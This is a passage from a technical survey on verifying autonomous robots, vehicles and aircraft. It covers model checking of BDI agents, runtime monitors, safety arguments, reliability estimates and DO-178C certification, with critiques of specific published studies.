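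Some of the properties are weaker than they look. One Dafny property requires the program to classify conditions as fine if wind and radiation are both below five. On its own, this property would be satisfied by a program that classified all conditions as fine, including a radiation storm. A separate property prevents the modelled rover from being at waypoint B when radiation there is too high.

The results also depend on one another. The AJPF property about reaching A can fail if the agent never receives notice that the rover has arrived. FDR4 proved that every command receives a result, which helps, but that result could be a report that the wheels are stuck. Cardoso and colleagues left linking the results for future work. Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues (2019), in *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics*, had already proposed linking them by stating in logic what each component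 assumes and guarantees.

Cardoso and colleagues do not report any errors or disagreements, or how many missions they simulated. Their study shows that four tools can be applied to one robot, but it gives little evidence of how many faults the tools would catch together.

### A van that calculates its risk of collision

*Hybrid Verification Technique for Decision-Making of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Al-Nuaimi, Wibowo and colleagues, 2021) uses one model checker before a vehicle drives and another while it is driving. The vehicle is an electric van that looks for a free space in a car park, normally at 5 miles per hour. It slows to 2 miles per hour if something moves within six metres ahead of it, and stops if the distance falls below three metres. Its BDI agent is written in sEnglish, a programming notation that resembles ordinary English.

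Before the van drives, the model checker MCMAS checks the agent's rules for inconsistency and instability. Rules are inconsistent if they can make the same statement both true and false, for example if one rule requires the van to stop and another requires it not to. They are unstable if the reasoning never settles, for example if one rule switches slow mode on whenever it is off and another switches it off whenever it is on. MCMAS explored 1,052,670 states in 0.038 seconds and found neither problem. These checks do not show that the rules are safe, because a rule requiring the van to speed up near pedestrians could be consistent and stable.

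While the van is driving, the agent builds a small probabilistic model of each moving person or car. In the published example, a pedestrian approaches the van and has a 60 per cent chance of walking straight on, a 30 per cent chance of moving behind a car and a 10 per cent chance of stopping. PRISM then calculates the highest probability that the van will come within a metre of each person or car, which is 25.2 per cent for the pedestrian and 0.3 per cent for an approaching car.

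The calculations took 36 and 19 milliseconds, within the agent's 100-millisecond reasoning cycle. Checking four such pedestrians one after another would take 144 milliseconds, longer than the cycle. If PRISM does not return a result in time, the agent delays its decision and slows or stops the van. The team never saw this happen in their tests.

The probabilities in the example are illustrative, so the 25.2 per cent is not a measured risk. A more serious concern is that the agent rejects an action only if the probability is above 50 per cent, as Al-Nuaimi (2020) explains in *Verification-Driven Design, Simulation and Implementation of a Self-Driving Vehicle*. It would therefore accept a one-in-four chance of a collision and rely on the fixed rules to slow or stop the van in time. Al-Nuaimi chose this threshold for demonstration, and a developer can change it.

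The formula that defines a collision also appears to contain an error. In both publications, it counts a collision only if this condition holds, along with the same condition for y:

```
(x2 > x1 and x2 − x1 ≤ 1)  or  (x1 > x2 and x1 − x2 ≤ 1)
```

Here x1 and x2 are the sideways positions of the van and the person or car, and y is the distance ahead. If a pedestrian stands directly in front of the van, x1 equals x2, so neither half of the condition is true. If the software uses the formula as printed, PRISM will not count a collision even when the van reaches the pedestrian.

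The team also built the system into a real Tata Ace van, with a laser scanner and nine cameras, and tested it in a small car park at a research centre in Sheffield. The van avoided objects and parked itself while a person on board held down a pedal that allowed it to move. Al-Nuaimi and colleagues state that the real and simulated vans used the same perception, agent, planning and control software. But the PRISM check had run only in simulation, and Al-Nuaimi lists putting it on the physical van as future work, so the physical trial shows that the agent can drive the van but not that the collision check works. The 2021 paper gives no success rate for the trial.

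### What the four studies have in common

The studies differ in how much physical testing they did and in how closely the checked software matched the software that ran:

| Study | Physical trials | Was it the same program throughout? | Problems that only one method found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover | 100 handovers with volunteers | The same control code in simulation and on the robot, but no BDI agent and a separate PRISM model | The crash (simulation); missed pulls and lost tracking (physical robot) |
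| Platoon | Rovers, probably without the agent | The same agent in AJPF and simulation, but separate automata for UPPAAL | None reported |
| Mars rover | None | The same agent in AJPF and simulation, but separate models for Dafny and FDR4 | None reported |
| Van | One small car park, without the PRISM check | The same agent in simulation and on the van, but the model checkers used models derived from it | None reported |

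The handover study may have found more problems partly because all its methods measured the same thing. When PRISM gave almost 100 per cent and the simulator gave 80, at least one of them had to be wrong. In the other studies, each tool checked a different property, so a mistake in one model was unlikely to contradict another tool's result. The lack of reported problems in those studies is therefore weak evidence that the systems had none.

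A team that uses different tools for different parts of the work can still check some of the tools' results against each other. Kamali and colleagues, for example, could have timed vehicles joining a platoon in TORCS and compared the times with UPPAAL's range of 50 to 90 seconds. If a simulated vehicle had taken 40 seconds to join, that would have revealed a mistake in the automata or the simulator.

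None of the four studies verified a BDI program with AJPF, tested it in simulation and then published results from physical trials. The handover study has the best physical evidence, but its robot had no rational agent. AJPF checked the platoon and rover agents directly, but neither study reports how its agent performed on a physical machine. The van's agent drove a real vehicle, but without the check intended to make its decisions safer.

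## From separate results to an argument about the whole system

The proofs, tests and simulations described so far each support a claim about part of a system. A claim about the whole system needs a further argument that connects them. Suppose the indoor robot must never hit a box that lies in its path. The argument is that the scanner and perception code turn the box into the belief obstacle, the agent responds to that belief by sending "stop", and the motor controller brakes in time. It rests on six premises:

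| Premise | Main evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent satisfies the property for all modelled inputs | Program model checking | The model checker or its interpreter has a fault |
| Real inputs stay within the model | An unrestricted environment model, or runtime verification | A faulty sensor reports a combination that the engineers excluded |
| The agent's beliefs match the world | Tests of sensors and perception code in real surroundings | The scanner misses the box |
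| The controllers carry out the agent's actions | Mathematical analysis, simulation and physical tests | The wheels slip on a wet floor |
| The property captures the requirement | Expert review and trials of the whole system | The formula requires a stop but sets no deadline |
| The deployed program behaves as the checked one | Shared source code and interpreter, and tests on the final hardware | The agents' operations interleave differently after deployment |

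One false premise breaks the argument. The premises also have to fit together in time and distance, which AJPF's property language cannot express. Suppose the robot drives at one metre per second and is two metres from the box when the scanner takes the reading that detects it. If perception takes 0.2 seconds, the agent takes 0.5 seconds and braking takes 0.6 metres, the robot stops after 1.3 metres. At two metres per second, the proof about the agent is unchanged, but the robot covers 1.4 metres before it starts to brake and needs about 2.4 metres more, so it hits the box.

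After an accident, investigators need to know which premise failed. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) compares two speeding cars. One has a false belief about the speed limit, so its decision may have been right given what it believed. The other knows the limit but believes that speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. Whether that was a bad decision depends on the requirement. German law, as the paper describes it, did not allow drivers to exceed the limit even to save a life, so "never exceed the limit" would be the right requirement there, but it would be too strict in a country that allows exceptions.

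Sometimes the argument has to connect several proofs. Dennis describes a rescue rover with two agents, one that chooses targets and one that carries out plans. The claim is that the rover heads for its charger when it needs to recharge. It depends on four smaller claims:

1. If the plan agent believes the battery is low and the charger is not the current target, it sends a recharge message.
2. If the target agent believes a recharge is needed, it makes the charger the target.
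3. Every route that the route planner suggests includes the target.
4. If the plan agent believes the charger is the target and has a plan to get there, it orders the rover to follow the route.

The argument has gaps. Nothing in it guarantees that the recharge message arrives or that the battery monitor is accurate. The claim about routes is also true of a planner that suggests no routes, which would leave the plan agent with nothing to follow. The argument therefore also needs a proof that the planner finds a route whenever one exists.

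### One description for the model checker and the monitor

An unrestricted environment model makes few assumptions about real inputs but can make the search too large. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, let engineers exclude some inputs and then check the exclusions while the system runs. The engineers write their assumptions once, in a small language called EAASL. A compiler turns them into a trace expression, a formal description of the permitted sequences of events. The team's software then generates both an environment model for AJPF and a monitor for the running system from the trace expression.

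EAASL has three kinds of constraint:

- A "when" constraint allows one belief only while another holds. For example, the driver accelerates only when it is safe.
- A "before" constraint fixes an order. For example, a rover's wheels must be ready before it can report that a movement is complete.
- A "cause" constraint links an action to its result. For example, ordering a camera mast to open always leads to the belief that it is open.

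The monitor is a small state machine. For the "when" constraint on the driver, it works as follows:

| What the car currently believes | Event that triggers an alarm |
|---|---|
| Unsafe, driver not accelerating | The driver starts to accelerate |
| Safe, driver not accelerating | None |
| Safe, driver accelerating | It stops being safe |

The last row makes the assumption stronger than it seems. If another car pulls in ahead, the alarm sounds even if the driver releases the pedal a tenth of a second later. The environment model for AJPF can withdraw both beliefs in a single step, while the monitor receives the two changes one after the other. This difference can only cause false alarms here, but it shows why a shared description does not guarantee that the two generated programs agree. Ferrando and colleagues leave a proof that they agree to future work.

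The first test case was a cruise-control agent with four yes-or-no inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. AJPF checked that once the car has believed it is safe, it always eventually believes either that it is safe or that it is braking. Without constraints, the check took 12 minutes 7 seconds and covered 7,378 states. Adding the "when" constraint above and requiring the driver to accelerate before the car could reach the speed limit reduced this to 4 minutes 33 seconds and 2,947 states.

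The constraint about the speed limit looks wrong for this agent, whose purpose is to reach the limit without the driver's help. If the agent did so on an ordinary journey, the monitor would raise an alarm. Part of the saving therefore comes from leaving out normal behaviour, which the restricted proof does not cover. Dennis reports a version of the study that instead assumed the driver never presses both pedals at once. This reduced the number of states from 4,906 to 1,677, a similar saving.

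Ferrando and colleagues then changed the agent so that it no longer overrode a driver who accelerated unsafely. The property was now false in the unrestricted model, because a driver who kept accelerating could stop the car from ever braking. It was still true in the restricted model, which contained no such driver. In a motorway simulation, the team could cause a crash by accelerating at the wrong moment, and the monitor reported the violation as soon as the unsafe acceleration began.

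The other case study was a simulated Curiosity rover that patrolled four waypoints. Its agent could receive eight beliefs from the environment, which gives 256 combinations. Without constraints, AJPF ran out of memory. With nine constraints, it finished in 51 seconds after exploring 10,438 states. AJPF proved that if the rover is at waypoint A with its mast open and arm closed, it eventually believes it is patrolling waypoint B with the mast closed and the arm open.

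The team then made the simulated mast fail to open. The agent sent the command to open it, received no confirmation and went on to turn the wheels. The monitor raised an alarm only at the wheel command, because that was the first event that broke the expected sequence. Since the monitor had no clock, it would not have raised an alarm if the agent had waited for the mast forever. Timed trace expressions exist, but the study did not use them.

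Monitoring took little time, averaging about 0.5 milliseconds per event for the car and 0.68 for the rover, and this did not increase as the run got longer. But the monitor receives only the beliefs that go to the agent, so it can check whether those inputs stay within the model but not whether they match the world. If a scanner misses a box, for example, the monitor receives no sign of the box either.

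### What to do after an alarm

An alarm from the monitor means that the proof no longer applies, but the system may not be in danger. For example, a driver who presses both pedals violates an assumption but may not cause a crash. Ferrando and colleagues do not try to separate dangerous violations from harmless ones. During development, engineers can correct the assumption and run AJPF again. In service, the system can record the violation, call a human operator or switch to a fail-safe mode.

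The right response depends on the machine. The indoor robot can usually stop and wait, but an aircraft has to keep flying. The fail-safe mode needs its own evidence, because it takes over when the agent's proof no longer applies.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes two incidents that show how hard it is to design a good alarm. In one of them, in May 1997, the pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' main displays.

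In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks that supplied them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer checked for low fuel, but the aircraft's warning system ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers did this to avoid false alarms.

The A300's monitor checked a poor indicator of a data fault, and the A340's warning system ignored a useful alarm. Both problems could occur without a fault in the monitor's code. Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring properties taken directly from the argument for the system's safety. On the A340, for example, checking how fuel was distributed among the tanks could have given a much earlier warning. For the indoor robot, a separate sensor could measure the distance to the nearest object without relying on the agent's beliefs.

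### When different methods share a mistake

A proof and a simulation may give the same result because they contain the same error. Suppose the engineers overlook that the head-on rule for aircraft requires a turn to the right. If they base both the formula AJPF checks and the simulator's pass criterion on this misreading, an aircraft that turns left will pass both checks.

The same problem affects backup systems. Experiments showed that engineers cannot count on separately written programs to fail independently, as they once hoped. Littlewood and Rushby explain that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random tenth of these and on no others. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail together on one input in a million, but they actually do so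 on one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, compare this with a safety argument with two "legs", or separate bodies of evidence. People expect two legs to give more confidence than one for much the same reason that they expect two programs to be more reliable than one.

A mistake shared by two methods can matter a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one program in ten has a dangerous fault, a proof misses 5 per cent of such faults and testing misses 10 per cent. If the misses are independent, only about one in 1,800 of the programs that pass both checks is faulty. Now suppose that half the faults come from misread requirements, which both methods always miss, and that the methods miss the other half independently at the same rates as before. About one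 in 19 of the programs that pass is then faulty. Improving the proof or running more tests would hardly change that figure.

Engineers can reduce this risk by having different people write the formulas and the pass criteria, each working from the original rule. They can also plant errors to test whether the checks catch them. If an agent that always turns left satisfies the formula for the head-on rule, the formula is incomplete. Disagreements between the model and the simulator can also reveal errors. The Liverpool team corrected the turn in its first checked model of VEC123 because the two gave different separations.

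### Putting a number on doubt about a proof

A proof gives a yes-or-no answer, while aviation safety limits are rates. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, connects the two with an idea from Littlewood, that software may be "possibly perfect". Perfect software never fails in operation, however long people use it. This is a stronger claim than correctness, because software can meet its written requirements and still fail if the requirements are wrong. An assessor who has studied the proof might be 99 per cent sure that a program is perfect. The remaining 1 per cent is the probability that it is imperfect:

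```
P(failure on a demand)  =  P(imperfect) × P(failure on a demand, if imperfect)
```

A demand is an occasion when the software has to act, such as an encounter with another aircraft. If the assessor has a 1 per cent doubt that the program is perfect, and an imperfect program would fail on one demand in 1,000, the probability of failure on a demand is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. If nobody knows how often an imperfect program would fail, the assessor can assume that it always does, which gives one in 100. Multiplying the two estimates assumes that they are independent, but they may not be, because a mistake that makes a program imperfect may also determine how often it fails.

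Testing can reduce the doubt. Suppose the assessor starts with a doubt of 1 per cent, and the program then handles 3,000 realistic, independent demands without failing. The effect depends on how often an imperfect program would fail:

| Failure rate if imperfect | Remaining doubt | Failure on the next demand | At least one failure in a million demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | 5 in 10 million | 0.05% |
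| 1 in 10,000 | 0.74% | 7 in 10 million | 0.74% |
| 1 in a million | 1.0% | 1 in 100 million | 0.63% |

Without the proof, the 3/N bound for 3,000 successful tests is only one failure in 1,000 demands. With the proof, the probability of failure on the next demand is at most about 1.2 in a million. This worst case occurs when an imperfect program would fail once in about 3,000 demands. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the 3/N bound does not use the assessor's prior beliefs. The tests almost rule out a fault that causes frequent failures but provide little evidence about one that causes rare failures. The last column shows why the doubt still matters for a system with a long service life.

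The assessor may not know which failure rate to assume. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) therefore looks for the most pessimistic prediction consistent with the few beliefs an assessor is willing to state. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes deriving the initial doubt from the operating record of earlier, similar systems.

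Rushby ranks the ways formal verification can mislead. The greatest concern is a formula or model that doesn't mean what its author intended, followed by gaps between what the engineers analysed and what runs, and lastly a fault in the verification tool. Rushby thinks careful work could reduce the doubt to about one in 10,000 for each of the first two concerns and one in 100,000 for the tool. These figures are judgements from experience rather than measured frequencies.

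The figures would be hard to justify for VEC123's Executive. Rushby leaves out misunderstood requirements, although he considers them the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. His examples are small safety monitors with simple requirements, while the Executive has to fly a whole mission. His figure for the tool also assumes a small trusted core or independent checkers, but AJPF runs an interpreter inside a large Java program.

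A simple backup is a better candidate. Littlewood and Rushby consider a system with two channels, either of which can make it safe. Channel A is complex and occasionally fails. Channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect. The bound on the probability of failure is roughly:

```
P(system fails on a demand)  ≤  C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

10^-5 + 10^-3 × 10^-2  =  2 × 10^-5
```

C is the probability of a problem that defeats both channels, such as a shared misunderstanding of the requirements. The multiplication is justified here, unlike for two ordinary programs, because B's perfection does not vary from one demand to the next, so a perfect B handles the hard demands too. The formula conservatively assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

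C limits what better engineering can achieve. If both channels became ten times better, the product would fall from 10^-5 to 10^-7, but the total would only halve, to about 10^-5. Littlewood and Rushby chose these values to be plausible and cautious, and they note that nobody had experience estimating the probability that software is imperfect. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

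The formula describes two channels that operate side by side, so it does not justify multiplying the doubt about a proof by the doubt about a test of the same program. It could apply to a robot whose agent is channel A and whose emergency stop is channel B, provided that the stop has its own sensors. If both depend on the same scanner, both can fail when it misses a box, and that shared failure belongs in C.

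### Can proof say anything about the whole system?

Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, argue that simulation and testing are the only feasible way to assess a whole autonomous system. They point out that such a system may contain a changing number of agents, pursue conflicting goals, and meet situations nobody foresaw. Engineers cannot adequately model all of this, so they cannot prove that the whole system is safe.

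Winikoff and Cranefield reached almost the opposite conclusion about BDI programs. They counted so many possible paths that they thought testing a whole agent system was infeasible, and they recommended using formal methods as well. Fisher's case for proof depends on separating decisions from control, which lets a model checker examine every decision without modelling the physical world.

These positions conflict less than they seem to because they concern different premises. Sifakis and Harel's objection applies to claims about the world, for example that a car will recognise a pedestrian or that twenty robots won't block one another. It is weaker against a proof with unrestricted inputs, which requires a list of the beliefs an agent can receive but no model of what causes them. Winikoff and Cranefield's path counts show that a simulator cannot try every decision, but they don't provide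 a way to test a sensor.

The lack of good models is also a problem for simulation, and Sifakis and Harel acknowledge that simulation and testing need work too. Existing methods rely on models and precise coverage goals. To apply them to autonomous systems, engineers would need much more powerful versions and clear criteria for success.

The published studies support using both formal verification and testing. Model checking found gaps in the satellite agents that tests had missed, and physical trials revealed sensor failures that the first model in the handover study had left out. Sifakis and Harel are right that the argument for a whole system cannot rest on proof alone, but that does not mean testing alone would be enough. They themselves favour designs that combine learned and model-based components.

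Their objection is more serious for agents that change during operation. In Sifakis and Harel's own design, an agent can acquire new concepts and goals to handle situations its designers did not foresee. AJPF checks a fixed program with a fixed list of inputs, so its proof would not cover a goal or plan the agent acquired later.

### Learned perception and new plans

Neural networks that recognise objects mainly affect the premise that the agent's beliefs match the world. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* restricts learning to narrow tasks such as classifying images and leaves the main decisions to a BDI agent. A proof about those decisions holds whichever classifier supplies the beliefs, as long as the beliefs stay within the environment model. The robot's safety still depends on the classifier's accuracy.

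A classifier's average accuracy is not enough to support the premise. Suppose it misses 1 per cent of obstacles in single images. If the errors were independent, it would miss the same obstacle in three images in a row only one time in a million. But poor light can make it miss the obstacle in every image, as the off-road vehicle's failures at night suggest. Engineers therefore need to measure errors under each kind of condition and over whole encounters.

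Sifakis and Harel note that manufacturers can update critical vehicle software remotely. If an update replaces only the classifier, the proof about the agent still holds, but the old perception tests no longer show that the agent's beliefs are accurate. Engineers must repeat those tests and also check that the new classifier does not send the agent a belief that the environment model lacks.

Learned plans affect more of the argument. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests that its design should also work for systems that learn new plans, provided that the agent and the component that explains its decisions can both read them. The explanations would help an inspector find out why a robot acted as it did, but an earlier proof would not cover the new plans.

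The same applies to a language model that writes plans for a BDI agent during a mission. Once the agent adopts a new plan, it is no longer the program that AJPF checked. The new plan may also pursue something other than what the user asked for, in which case even a correct proof would be about the wrong property. Engineers could run the model checker again before the agent adopts each plan, but this may take too long, since checking a single property of VEC123's Executive took almost two hours.

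A more practical design would let the language model propose goals from a fixed list and leave the plans unchanged. AJPF could then treat each proposed goal as another input and check every possibility. It could prove, for example, that the robot stops for obstacles whatever goal the language model proposes. This would not show that the goals are sensible, because a robot could obey every safety rule and still drive back and forth between two rooms without doing anything useful.

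## What regulators accept as evidence

For aircraft software, a regulator compares the applicant's evidence with the objectives in DO-178C, which the American standards organisation RTCA publishes. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. The developers of an agent such as VEC123's Executive would have to meet these objectives or persuade the regulator to accept something equivalent.

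### Objectives instead of failure rates

DO-178C does not ask developers to measure how often their software fails. It gives the software a level that depends on the worst effect a failure could have, and the level determines which objectives apply:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition's separate effect on a decision |
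| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set coverage of the code |

The dispute over whether a collision-avoidance failure is catastrophic or only major is therefore a choice between Levels A and C. Their lists of objectives differ by only nine, but the levels differ more in how thoroughly developers must check the software. Suppose a program acts when recharge is a goal and path is a belief. At Level C, at least one test must run that line of code. At Level B, the condition must be true in one test and false in another. Level A takes three tests (both parts true, only the first true, only the second true) to show that each part can change the result by itself. At Level A, people who did not do the original work must also verify 30 of the 71 objectives, compared with five at Level C.

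Many of the objectives concern the steps from a requirement to a running program. Developers break the system's requirements down into more detailed ones, write the code and compile it. They must be able to trace every requirement to code and every piece of code to a requirement. Tests must then show that the compiled program meets its requirements, handles abnormal inputs and works on the aircraft's own computer.

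The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as a way of showing that software complies with FAA regulations. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D*, applicants should meet all of DO-178C's objectives for their software's level, along with any that apply from its companion documents.

### When a proof can replace a test

Of the companion documents that RTCA lists, DO-333 (formal methods) and DO-330 (software tool qualification) matter most for model checking.

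DO-333 lets developers use formal analysis for many checks that would otherwise need a review or a test. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning. The method must be sound, which means it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Developers must also justify their assumptions and show that their formulas match the requirements.

Regulators still require some tests, because a proof about a program cannot show that it works on its hardware. Developers who replace tests with proofs also lose the usual coverage measure, which counts the code that the tests ran. They must show in other ways that the proofs cover every requirement, that no requirements are missing and that the code does nothing unintended.

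In *DO 333 case studies*, Cofer and Miller applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation, which reasons about whole ranges of values at once, to a flight guidance system with two channels. They present the results as examples of acceptable evidence, not as a complete certification effort. Because a flight guidance system is conventional avionics software, the studies support model checking in general more than its use on BDI agents.

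Developers must also qualify a verification tool under DO-330 if they rely on its results without checking them another way. A tool that could insert an error into the software needs more evidence than a model checker, which can only miss one. AJPF would probably need the lowest of the five qualification levels. It would need the next level up for Level A or B software if developers also used its proofs to justify dropping other checks.

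Researchers have tried part of this work in simulated qualifications, which carry no official approval. NASA's *DO 330 case studies KT* describes simulated qualifications of CodeHawk, a static analyser, and Java PathFinder, the model checker on which AJPF is built. NASA's *DO 330 case studies RC* covers a similar exercise for Kind 2, another model checker. Even a real qualification of Java PathFinder would not cover the agent library, the Gwendolen interpreter or the property checking that AJPF adds.

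Wagner and Cofer investigated a way to avoid qualifying the model checker. The model checker produces a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate program can check, and developers qualify only that program. For the repaired indoor robot, the certificate could be the list of its 19 reachable states. The checking program would try all eight readings from each state, 152 turns in total, and confirm that every turn ends in a listed state and that no listed state breaks the property. It would not depend on AJPF's search, but it would still need a trustworthy way to calculate each turn, which for a Gwendolen agent means the interpreter.

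### The taxi rule, step by step

One of VEC123's simplest properties, based on the rule against taxiing without permission, shows how much work would remain. AJPF proved that whenever the Executive believes it is taxiing, it also believes it has clearance.

| Step | What the VEC123 study provides | What an applicant would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Set the level | A rule about taxiing | An assessment of the worst result of breaking it |
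| State the requirement | A formula and its assumptions | An independent check that the formula captures the rule |
| Trace it to the code | Plans that request clearance and then a route | Records linking every plan to a requirement |
| Prove it | A successful AJPF check | A qualified tool and evidence for the assumptions |
| Test the compiled program | Simulated flights | Tests on the aircraft's computer |
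| Show that nothing is missing | 23 properties | A complete set of requirements and no unintended behaviour |

The level could well be A, since an aircraft that taxis without permission might cross a runway in front of a landing airliner.

Tracing the rule to the code is fairly easy. *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* prints plans in which the Executive obtains its fuel level and position and then asks air traffic control for clearance. In a later plan, the Executive requests a taxi route only if it believes it has received clearance. The plans store this belief as `atc(tcg,R)`, but the formula uses `taxiClearanceGiven`, so an assessor would need a record connecting the two.

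Showing that the formula captures the rule is harder, because the formula does not require the clearance to be current. Suppose a controller gives permission and then withdraws it because a vehicle has broken down on the taxiway. If the Executive never deletes its old belief, it can keep taxiing without violating the formula. This concern is realistic, because AJPF found the same kind of mistake in the plans that handle fuel. The team also assumes that the Planner produces only routes for which the aircraft has clearance, so part of the rule depends on a component that AJPF did not check.

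Finally, the aircraft would carry the Gwendolen interpreter and a Java virtual machine as well as the Executive's plans. An applicant would need evidence about the interpreter and the virtual machine at the same level as for the agent.

### Reactions, rules and principles

DO-178C helps a regulator judge whether software meets its requirements, but nobody has written down everything a pilot should do. Fisher and colleagues try to fill this gap in their 2020 framework. They point out that certification usually assumes that engineers can identify a limited set of hazards in advance, and that these will not change during the system's life. That assumption is doubtful for a robot that works in people's homes, and more so for one that learns.

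Their framework divides an autonomous system's behaviour into three layers. The examples come from aviation, and the last column summarises the kinds of evidence they discuss:

| Layer | What it does | Example | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Responds directly to the surroundings | Autopilot | Simulation, tests, proofs about control systems, runtime verification |
| Rules | Follows explicit rules in normal situations | Rules of the Air | Model checking, theorem proving, static analysis, tests, runtime verification |
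| Principles | Decides what to do when the rules do not fit | Airmanship | Program model checking of the agent's reasoning, runtime monitors for ethical limits |

Not every machine needs all three. A robot vacuum cleaner can simply switch itself off when something unexpected happens, while an aircraft cannot.

The principles layer has the least evidence behind it. Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing it. In one early study, researchers gave an unmanned aircraft a simple ranking of outcomes to use when no rule applied, and formally verified its choices. Such a proof can show that the agent follows the ranking, but not whether the ranking is right. Fisher and colleagues list agreement on that question among the challenges for regulators.

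They are more confident about the lower layers and, in self-driving cars, consider existing techniques and regulations sufficient. The published vehicle studies give less reason for confidence. As printed, the van's collision formula does not count a pedestrian directly ahead, and AJPF could not verify the platoon agent once the agent included procedures for late messages.

Fisher and colleagues suggest finding the missing requirements by looking at how authorities license people for the same job. Some tests would have to change, because software could memorise the answers to a written exam without being able to apply them. Assessors should use scenarios or proofs instead. They should also check that the system has the right priorities. For example, an aircraft about to crash should tell air traffic control and enter a prohibited but unpopulated area rather than obey the boundary and come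 down in a town.

Licensing also does not test abilities that examiners take for granted. A pilot would notice if a wing came off, and knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts. When an engine exploded on Qantas flight 32 in 2010, the aircraft produced many seemingly unrelated alerts, but the pilot realised what had happened and landed safely. Software has this kind of understanding only if someone builds it in, so the requirements must specify it.

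Regulators would also have to specify how much useful work they expect from a system. An automated air traffic control system could prevent every conflict by grounding all aircraft. Fisher and colleagues therefore want the requirements to include a minimum level of traffic or a maximum wait for take-off.

### A landing site, as a pilot would choose it

Costello and Xu, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, also start from what people must do to qualify, but they concentrate on one decision. Helicopter pilots in the US Navy and Marine Corps sometimes have to land at unprepared sites, for which they use a checklist called SWEEP: size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route, and power. Costello and Xu interviewed senior officers who qualify these pilots and followed several junior pilots through qualification.

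The Navy certifies an aircraft by having specialists review evidence about it, but it qualifies a pilot partly on trust. A candidate completes 17 training events for these landings, including 36 hours of flying, and must eventually convince a commanding officer that their judgement is sound when things go wrong. Costello and Xu look for evidence that could replace that trust.

They turn the checklist into eight checks that a controller would apply to each possible site. The limits are for an H-60 helicopter:

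| Check | Required result |
|---|---|
| Size | A circle 75 feet across |
| Slope | At most 5 degrees forward or aft and 2 degrees sideways |
| Obstructions | Nothing in the circle that would prevent a safe landing |
| Wind | A headwind of 2 to 20 knots and a crosswind below 5 knots |
| Power | A margin of 10 per cent throughout the approach and landing |
| Elevation | Below 3,000 feet |
| Approach | A valid route to a hover over the site |
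| Escape | A valid route back from any point on the approach |

Eight checks can produce 2^8 = 256 combinations of results, and the controller may land only if all eight pass. It then repeats the checklist until touchdown and abandons the landing if anything changes. Within these limits, it can choose for itself. On a large empty field, for example, many spots would pass, and nobody has to predict which one the helicopter will use.

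Costello and Xu wrote the conditions in PVS, a theorem prover, and applied them to 11 imaginary sites. The specification rejected the ten sites that each failed one condition. Four naval commanders with authority to qualify pilots agreed that the checks would be sufficient if the assumptions behind them held. Costello and Xu do not present this as formal verification of software, because nobody had yet written the controller. Simulation and flight tests were to follow.

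With this approach, a regulator can know exactly when the controller must not land. But the logic checked in PVS is little more than eight conditions joined by "and", and most of a pilot's skill lies in deciding whether each condition is true. For example, a pilot must distinguish a tumbleweed, which will blow away as the helicopter descends, from a tall bush, which may tip it over. The proposal assumes that the sensors can make this distinction, so it moves much of the judgement from the decision to perception.

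Checking the numbers is just as important as checking the logic. Costello and Xu give an empty football field in calm wind as an example of a good site, but their wind check requires at least 2 knots, so the site would fail if there were no wind. PVS would not reveal this, because the specification contains only the statement that the wind is within limits. A simulated landing on a still day could reveal it immediately.

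The controller is also stricter than a pilot. Pilots abandon some low-priority missions when a site has no escape route, which implies that they may accept the risk for more important ones, but the controller would always refuse. In terms of Fisher and colleagues' framework, Costello and Xu have specified the rules layer but not the principles. This simplifies the evidence, but a rescue helicopter that can never make an exception may leave behind someone a pilot would have saved.

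### Systems that watch their own certificate

All this evidence describes a system at the time of certification, but parts later wear out and surroundings change. In 2018, Fisher, Collins and colleagues proposed in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that a system should check for itself whether it is still within the limits of its certificate. They call this self-certification, a term that usually refers to a manufacturer declaring that its own product meets the regulations. The system would detect when it was leaving the certified limits, or about to, and act to keep the problem from getting worse, but it would not issue itself a new certificate.

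A rational agent would make these decisions using four models:

- The safety model describes the limits and assumptions from the original certification.
- The self model describes the system's parts, how they should behave and what condition they are in.
- The task model contains the system's goals and schedule.
- The interaction model sets out what the system must tell people, and how.

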